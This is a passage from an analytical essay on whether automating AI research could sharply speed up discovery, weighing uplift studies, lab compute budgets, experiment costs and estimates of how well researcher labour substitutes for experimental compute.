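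Nobody knows where the ceiling is, and Trammell doesn't estimate it. The proposed experiment is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. This would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Until someone runs the experiment, it is unclear whether a laboratory with a million artificial researchers could use all of them or only a small fraction.

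### What experiments with today's AI tools have found

Full automation is still hypothetical, but researchers already use AI tools. Several groups have tried to measure the uplift, the factor by which these tools multiply a researcher's output. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and some without, and found that they took 20% longer with AI.

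METR started a larger experiment that August with newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its data unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who declined are likely to be the ones AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

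*We need to get serious about uplift studies* describes comparing people using one model with people using the next, since too few people are willing to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, used this design. All participants tried to make the same fine-tuning script (code that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

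Random assignment makes this better evidence than most. But the 1.8 figure compares two AI tools, not working with AI and working without it, and it comes from a single task with an easily measured goal. The study timed human work, so the result measures labour saved and has no direct bearing on calendar time or computing costs. Even if people became 1.8 times faster at every research task, discovery would be only about 1.3 times faster under Forethought's formula.

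Evidence from everyday programming is less encouraging. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated this as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), the rate at which developers merged finished work into a project's shared code barely changed. Adopting a coding agent at all had made a much bigger difference than the choice of model.

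The two results are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers may have lost less than the gap METR measured. The amount of work merged also depends on reviewers and on how much there is to do, whereas a participant told to make a script faster can always use a better tool to speed it up further.

Self-reports give similar figures. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported value of their work with AI increased by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. METR doubts that the gain is this large, with good reason, because developers in its 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect when they said it had made them about 20% faster.

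### Converting code into research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asks how much more research that extra code implies.

Suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

output = code^c × other work^(1 − c)

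Here c is the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of the values people consider reasonable. If other work stays the same and the amount of code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, assumes that code can stand in for other work to a moderate degree. The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 in the formula. If σ is lower, the scarcer kind of work limits the output. One would expect the answer to depend heavily on σ, but Kwa finds that it hardly does:

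| σ between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who become faster at coding spend the saved time on other work. To write eight times as much code in fewer hours, they would need AI to make each hour of coding enormously more productive. If code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, so a modest speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. In both cases, total output rises by a factor of a little under three.

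That agreement is partly luck. For small changes around σ = 1, the effect of σ is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the increase in code. This expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and 0.08 at the 8-fold increase Anthropic reported. If Anthropic had reported a 100-fold increase, it would be about 6, and the uplift would depend heavily on σ.

AI probably speeds up work on routine code more than work on important code, where mistakes have serious consequences. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. But the calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

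The eightfold increase is the weak point, because AI models often write more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2. Kwa replies that Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, over a period when AI was already writing most of the code, so wordiness can't explain most of that rise.

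Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. One suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy as human code and that about half of the remainder might have very little value. Useful code would then have increased by a factor of about 2.7, for which the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Commenters added that much of Anthropic's new code probably goes into products, which can be a sensible use of staff time but doesn't advance research. Employees may also write more code because managers can easily count it.

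A more basic objection is that line counts alone don't show whether code is valuable. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and infers that code must be valuable because they write so much of it. A sceptic who believes that code is a poor substitute for good ideas can infer instead that researchers spend too much time on it. Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That seems plausible for a company whose staff use these tools all day, though I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

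Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute the rest. By that rule, even an uplift of 2.8 would make discovery only about 1.8 times faster if compute stayed the same.

### The work that isn't coding

METR's pilot and Kwa's calculation both concern programming and optimisation. Someone speeding up a script can make a change, time the result and keep what works. Finding a new architecture also takes original ideas and the research taste to choose among them. Better coding tools would have given the teams that built vector reasoning into small models their unimpressive scores sooner, but would not have shown them how the idea performs at scale.

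Reducing the labour needed for coding helps where there are many untested ideas, as there are for recurrent language models. One software developer who responded to Kwa described a limit in product work, where the team can now try more ideas but comes up with good ones about as often as before.

AI systems are still weaker at this kind of judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR's November 2026 capability update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but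 it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm.

METR (2026) reached a similar view of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, finding it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

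Forethought's 900-fold increase assumes full automation, and partial automation may produce a much smaller increase. In Kwa's model, if coding is half the job and σ is 0.5, even instantaneous coding would raise a researcher's output only fourfold, because the other half would still take as long as now. For labour to grow by a factor of hundreds, AI has to take over the judgement as well as the programming.

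## Would there be much more compute for experiments?

In Forethought's formula, 900 times as much thinking makes discovery only 15 times faster, partly because experimental compute stays constant. A laboratory can start another copy of an AI researcher within moments, but adding compute for experiments means manufacturing chips, installing them in a data centre and supplying them with power.

A laboratory that wants to run more experiments this month can buy or rent chips, or it can reassign chips from final training runs, from serving customers, or from running the AI systems that do the research. How much it can gain by reassigning chips depends on how it divides its compute now.

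### How laboratories divide their compute

The best-known estimate is for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports based on documents for investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on serving its models, and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which put research compute at $2 billion. It then added training and research together to get about $5 billion for research and development (R&D), because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

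Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released over roughly the same period. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $0.4 billion. All the final runs together cost about $0.5 billion, or 10% of R&D compute spending.

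The other 90% covers more than experiments, although people often describe it that way. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that it also includes synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from) and models that the company never releases. The percentages are also shares of spending, not of operations. Research chips spend more time idle while jobs fail or people fix bugs, so experiments probably account for less than 90% of the operations.

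Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the search, but three companies are too few to tell. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, while Z.ai's doesn't.

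In 2025, OpenAI used a larger share of its compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts R&D's share at roughly half, whereas the 2024 figures imply nearly three-quarters. R&D spending still grew, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, even though Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

The newest figures come from Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to R&D, and by the company's estimate less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic also published figures for one week in July, when AI-driven R&D used about 12% of its AI R&D compute and safety work used about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research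 Compute in July*, 2026).

### What a laboratory could reallocate

Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and divides them as OpenAI did in 2025, with 50 serving customers and 50 doing R&D. If final runs still take a tenth of R&D, they occupy 5 chips. In the table, the other 45 count as experimental compute. The last column uses Forethought's weight of 0.5 for experimental compute, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of that compute.

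| Chips moved to experiments | Chips for experiments | Increase in experimental compute | Pace of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 1x | 1x |
| All those doing final training | 50 | 1.11x | 1.05x |
| Half of those serving customers | 70 | 1.56x | 1.25x |
| All those serving customers | 95 | 2.1x | 1.45x |
| All of the above | 100 | 2.2x | 1.49x |

If experiments already use 90% of a laboratory's R&D compute, giving them the other 10% would increase experimental compute by only a ninth. The laboratory would have to stop training new models to do this, and discovery would speed up by about 5%. Turning away every customer would roughly double experimental compute, but the laboratory would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. At Anthropic, customers use less than a third of the compute, so turning them away would increase the compute available for everything else by less than half.

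The chips that serve customers aren't spare either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand, and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. Laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want. A laboratory that overestimates demand has chips left over for research, but it can hardly plan on that.

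Running artificial researchers, however, would leave fewer chips for experiments. In Forethought's formula, the pace of discovery depends on the number of copies raised to the power of 0.3 and on experimental compute raised to the power of 0.5. If both share a fixed pool of chips, discovery is fastest when the researchers get three-eighths of the pool and experiments get five-eighths. If running the 30,000 researchers took three-eighths of the chips, full automation would speed up discovery about 12-fold instead of 15-fold, a modest loss. Laboratories still seem some way from such a split, judging by Anthropic's 12% in July.

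### How quickly new chips arrive

Experimental compute will clearly grow a lot over a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic started later but is growing faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

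But a sudden advance has to happen within months. At fourfold annual growth, experimental compute rises only 1.4-fold in three months. That would speed up discovery by about a fifth if nothing else changed.

The acceleration would be smaller than even that fifth, because research inputs have been growing at roughly this rate for years and the usual pace of progress already depends on that growth. The laboratory could exceed that pace through compute alone only if its compute grew faster than it already does.

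Money is probably not the first obstacle to getting more compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the frontier. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). A laboratory also has a stronger incentive to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

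A single laboratory could rent existing chips instead of waiting for factories to make more. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories, and SpaceX already rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company confident of a breakthrough could outbid others for such capacity, which looks like the most realistic route to a jump in compute within months.

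It works less well when several laboratories do it at once, and none can keep repeating it for long. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that speeding up compute production much further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

### What a convincing test costs

Experimental compute is valuable for the tests it pays for, and two opposite forces act on the cost of a test.

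Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any particular experiment. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 because of algorithmic progress. A researcher who wants to compare designs at GPT-2's level can now run hundreds of comparisons with the compute that one used to need, and cheaper hardware allows still more.

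But a company won't rebuild its flagship model based on a comparison at GPT-2's level. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says you want to be sure that "you've algorithmically got the right thing" before you pay for a long pretraining run. A larger final run requires a larger test.

Suppose a laboratory adopts a new architecture only after a test that uses 1% as much compute as the final run. If the compute used in final runs grows fourfold a year, so does the compute needed for a convincing test, and a laboratory whose experimental compute also grows fourfold a year can run the same number of tests each year. If final runs stop growing while experimental compute keeps growing at that rate, the number of tests it can run quadruples each year.

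The size of final runs is usually secret, but in December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and outside estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

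GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a model at Kaplan's limit takes only five times as many. Since 2023, Anthropic's yearly spending on compute has grown about 90-fold, so convincing tests have probably become much more affordable for the company.

A test at 1% of 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴, as many as the Magic run that cost about $4 million. Half of Anthropic's $8.9 billion bill would pay for more than a thousand such tests in six months. The real number is certainly far lower, because the budget also has to cover post-training research, synthetic data, failed jobs and the final runs. Still, a laboratory with this much money could afford to test several candidate successors to the transformer at a respectable scale. If it doesn't, it probably expects more from other uses of the chips.

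Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if compute now contributes more through experiments than through the size of final runs. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a further conclusion by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that capabilities may improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

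### How much compute past innovations used

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculated how much compute was used to discover 36 pretraining innovations. Each was used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, or in one of their predecessors. They include changes to architecture as well as data processing, training methods and ways of spreading work over many chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

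The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Magic's run of 10²³ operations cost about $0.5 million, and at the same price per operation the transformer experiments would cost about $200 today. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 15 times as many as the transformer experiments.

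Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Several of these produce mathematically identical results more efficiently, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to find out whether it still learns. Their experiments may still need a lot of hardware for a short time. The experiments for ZeRO, which divides a model's training memory among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

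Among the innovations that did need substantial compute, the number of operations per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s.

Barnett finds that researchers with more hardware used more operations. They may have needed the extra compute, or they may have simply used what they had, so it doesn't follow that discoveries *require* 2.5 times as much compute every year.

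Barnett then asked which of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. Capping compute at either the amount used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips would have blocked only about half of them. This probably overstates the effect, because researchers under a cap would have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though caps at the levels projected for 2028 might slow it somewhat.

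The totals leave out a lot:

- A paper reports the experiments that worked, and seldom the failures before them.
- The later tests that showed an innovation still helps in a large model often appear in other papers, or in none.
- The sample contains no secret methods from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which work at the largest scales.
- It also leaves out post-training, where laboratories now spend far more compute than they used to.

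For architectures, the first two gaps matter most. The $200 paid for evidence that the transformer worked well at translation, but not that it would still be the best design at a million times the compute. Barnett's figures are therefore good evidence that researchers can find an architecture with little compute, but much weaker evidence about the cost of adopting one, which is where a frontier laboratory spends the most.

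### A model with compute as the only input

Whitfill and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the importance of compute. In their main model, experimental compute, E, is the only research input:

g_A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

This is the law of idea production with E in place of research effort. Under it, adding researchers would have no effect. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace of discovery would immediately require four times as much experimental compute. The laboratory in the table could not free that much even if it stopped serving customers and doing final runs.

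Whitfill and colleagues use the model to forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. They assume that it depends on effective compute, or training compute multiplied by A. Once growth settles down, A grows r times as fast as experimental compute. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, effective compute grows at:

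g + r × g = (1 + r) × g

Since both the time horizon and compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon. If r is 1, half of that slowdown would come from slower growth in final training runs and the other half from slower discovery.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute in close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, as the model requires, with some flattening at the top. They call this limited evidence. The comparison tests only the effect of training compute on capability, not the more contestable assumption that experiments alone determine how fast algorithms improve.

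The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability is then predicted for 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. OpenAI's current spending doesn't contradict the projections, because the slowdown isn't due yet.

The model rules out a sudden advance from automated researchers by assumption, so it can't be used to judge whether one would happen. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they left out labour partly to keep the mathematics simple. The model also assumes that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, but in 2025 OpenAI's R&D spending nearly doubled while the final training run for its flagship model shrank.

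An appendix adds human labour to the model. Suppose labour and experimental compute have equal weight and have been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves while labour keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress slows by a quarter instead of a half. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the formula's assumption that labour can replace compute to a moderate degree.

Researchers have not always seen compute as their main constraint. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (2023). More respondents said that a lack of talent limited their choice of projects than said a lack of compute did, and more would have spent extra funding on people than on compute.

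Frontier laboratories may well be different. Most researchers in such a survey can publish useful results from small models, without having to show that an idea works at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Frontier laboratories can also pay for the talent that others lack, so something else is more likely to limit them. The survey also predates coding agents. A researcher who once spent a week programming an experiment can now have several ready in a day, and needs more chips to run them.

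## Can extra researchers make up for scarce compute?

Suppose a laboratory can multiply its research labour by 900 within months but its compute for experiments by only 1.4. How much faster it makes discoveries depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A good researcher can use less compute by picking the three most promising ideas out of ten, testing them on small models and stopping a failing run early. But someone eventually has to train the network to find out whether it works.

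Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The inputs here are researcher labour and experimental compute, whereas Kwa applied σ to code and other work.

### A formula with a ceiling

The constant-elasticity production function combines the two inputs into research effort:

R = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour L and experimental compute E are multiples of today's amounts, so L, E and research effort R all equal 1 now. Currently, 1% more labour adds α% to research effort. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

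At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^α × E^(1 − α). Forethought uses this function to estimate that 900 times the thinking makes discovery 15 times faster. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, assumes something similar for labour and compute.

If ρ is negative, increasing L alone can raise R only up to a limit. With α = 0.5 and E fixed at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and R approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). This limit is 2⁵, or 32, for ρ = −0.2 and 2^2.5, or about 5.7, for ρ = −0.4. If ρ is zero or more, R can grow without limit.

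| ρ | σ | R with 10x labour | R with 900x labour | R with 100,000x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 240 | 25,000 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | 316 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If λ is 1, the pace of discovery initially changes by these same factors. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises only by their square roots, so a ceiling of 32 on research effort becomes a ceiling of 5.7 on the pace.

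In the earlier illustration, an advance as big as the transformer arrives once every nine years on average. Even with λ = 1 and unlimited researchers, the chance of such an advance in a given three-month period would be at most 59% for ρ = −0.2 and 15% for ρ = −0.4.

The ceiling also depends on labour's weight, α, because it equals (1 − α)^(1/ρ). Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending at frontier companies, and they use two-thirds. Labour's weight is then one-third, which lowers the ceilings from 32 to 7.6 and from 5.7 to 2.8. Even under Cobb-Douglas, 900 times the labour would then raise research effort less than tenfold.

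### Evidence from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses such a ceiling to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up AI progress without any growth in hardware. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is 0.7 (a ρ of about −0.4). Epoch AI concludes that with this value the explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

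Epoch AI also notes that, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI concedes that it doesn't show how poorly labour substitutes for them.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives many reasons not to apply the estimate from factories to AI research. Estimates from the wider economy put ρ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, between −1.2 and −0.15. This implies that adding researchers without adding compute could make progress at most about 2 to 100 times faster.

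One problem is that the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in typical studies, while automated research would change it by a factor of hundreds or more. The ceiling has almost no effect over a twofold range. In the formula, doubling labour raises research effort 1.41-fold if ρ is 0 and 1.38-fold if it is −0.4. An economist would need very clean data to detect that difference, let alone extrapolate from it.

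Most studies also cover short periods, and longer ones find higher values of ρ. Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of extra workers at first, but later invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. This takes years in a factory, but Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be optimistic for architecture research. The obvious reorganisation there is to rely more on small tests, but researchers need large tests to learn which small ones to trust.

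Factory data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if a company's staff of median researchers were replaced with researchers as good as its best. If that is right, better talent alone could speed up progress by about the maximum that ρ = −0.4 allows for any amount of labour.

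Davidson gives more weight to a judgement about the ceilings. If a laboratory today gained trillions of superintelligent researchers, they could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every part of the system. Forethought finds it implausible that they would speed up software progress less than tenfold, which rules out values of ρ below −0.3, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than 30-fold. Davidson's best guess is therefore that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. This reasoning infers ρ from an intuition about the ceiling, and Davidson admits that a sceptic can simply accept a low one.

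The last reason on the list is that AI can improve by many routes, such as better scaffolding or better data, and a company can choose whichever needs the least compute. This is a good reply to doubts about fast AI progress in general, but it gives much less support to a forecast of a new architecture. If laboratories turned to scaffolding because testing architectures took too much compute, AI could improve quickly while still using the transformer.

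Within Davidson's range, Forethought expects compute to make little difference early on but a large difference once labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, the difference is already threefold when labour grows 900-fold, with research effort rising 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 30-fold at ρ = 0. This matters for a breakthrough that has to arrive within months. Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

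### What past growth implies

Compute for AI experiments has grown much faster than research labour. Very roughly, the available compute rose 100-million-fold in the thirteen years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, while labour at the frontier rose perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

If ρ is −0.4 and the inputs have equal weight today, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have increased research effort by only about 1%. If the weights were equal in 2012 instead, compute would now be so plentiful that extra chips would add almost nothing to research effort, yet companies still want more chips than they can get. Neither result is believable, and a ρ close to zero avoids both, because under Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) a given percentage increase in either input has the same percentage effect on research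 effort, however fast the other grows.

However, the input that matters may be the number of near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute. A company deciding whether to adopt a design wants tests reasonably close in size to its final training run, say 1% as large. Final runs have grown enormously, so the number of such tests has grown far less than compute and may have fallen. Labour has risen perhaps 100-fold in a decade, or tenfold after allowing for overlap and weaker recruits. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at the start, a tenfold rise in labour relative to experiments lowers the gain from 1% more labour from 0.5% to 0.28%. Researchers would then complain about scarce compute while companies still paid a lot for researchers, which is roughly what happens.

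Forethought answers this objection by pointing out that training runs have grown faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it didn't. This is a strong argument against a σ close to zero, where extra labour can't compensate for missing experiments at all. It is weaker against a σ of 0.7, because labour grew over the same period and could have partly compensated.

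A thought experiment also suggests that faster and better researchers could achieve much more with the same chips. If a company had all of OpenAI's chips, but its researchers thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median, its progress would surely be much slower, maybe by a factor of ten. Yet at ρ = −0.4, a tenth of the labour cuts research effort about fourfold, while ten times the labour raises it only 2.4-fold. It would be an odd coincidence if the gains from faster and better thinking dropped off just above the level of the researchers AI companies happen to employ.

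Some of this is no coincidence, because companies choose their mix of inputs. A company with more chips than its staff could use would hire more people, so we should expect both staff and chips to be scarce. The slow researchers would not ask for more compute, since they couldn't write the code to use what they had, whereas real researchers ask for it constantly. But companies' choice of inputs explains only the number of staff. No company has been able to hire people who think ten times faster, so companies couldn't keep raising thinking speed until further gains stopped being useful. Even the slow company could use extra chips, by running every test at full size or searching through designs automatically.

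### Estimates from four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provided a first estimate of σ for frontier AI research itself. It uses 27 yearly observations through 2024, covering DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023).

They didn't measure discoveries. They inferred σ from how the companies responded to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more of whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

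ln(E / L) = σ × ln(w / c) + constant

Here w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with σ = 1 will use ten times as much compute per researcher, and its budget split won't change. With σ = 2 it will use 100 times as much, and with σ = 0.5 only about three times.

In the first specification, E is raw compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour easily replaces compute. With α = 0.5, 900 times as much labour would raise research effort about 300-fold, and adding more labour could raise it without limit.

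The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

number of experiments = x × E / T

T is the compute used to train frontier models, and x is how many times smaller than a frontier run a test can be while still predicting that run's result. If a test a thousandth of the size is good enough, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the scarcer input limits progress, and 900 times the labour with the same number of experiments would add nothing.

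The same history can produce both answers. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that wages stay constant, compute becomes ten times cheaper, compute per researcher rises 100-fold, and frontier training runs grow 1,000-fold.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
| Units per researcher | Rise 100-fold | Fall to a tenth |
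| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

In both columns, the company's spending on compute rises tenfold relative to wages. If compute got cheaper, the company must have readily replaced researchers with it, whereas if experiments got more expensive, the company spent more because researchers couldn't do without them.

Better algorithms could change the estimate in the first column. If they let the same chips run ten times as many experiments, the effective price of compute fell 100-fold and effective compute per researcher rose 1,000-fold, so σ would be 1.5 instead of 2. They don't affect the second column, because they help the final run as much as the tests.

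Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wage differences taken from local pay levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

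In the first column, one change to the price calculation moves σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the second column but not the first. A σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling, though a very high one, at over 300 times today's research effort. So even if raw compute is the right input, the conclusion that labour easily replaces compute depends on a debatable choice of prices.

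Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, which is the largest weakness in the data. They estimated it by dividing each company's training compute by three, because a news report had put OpenAI's ratio of research to training spending at 1:3 in 2024. This method gives a cost of about $30 million for OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 combined, while press reports put it at about $1 billion for 2024 alone. An error of constant size would change only the constant in the equation, not σ.

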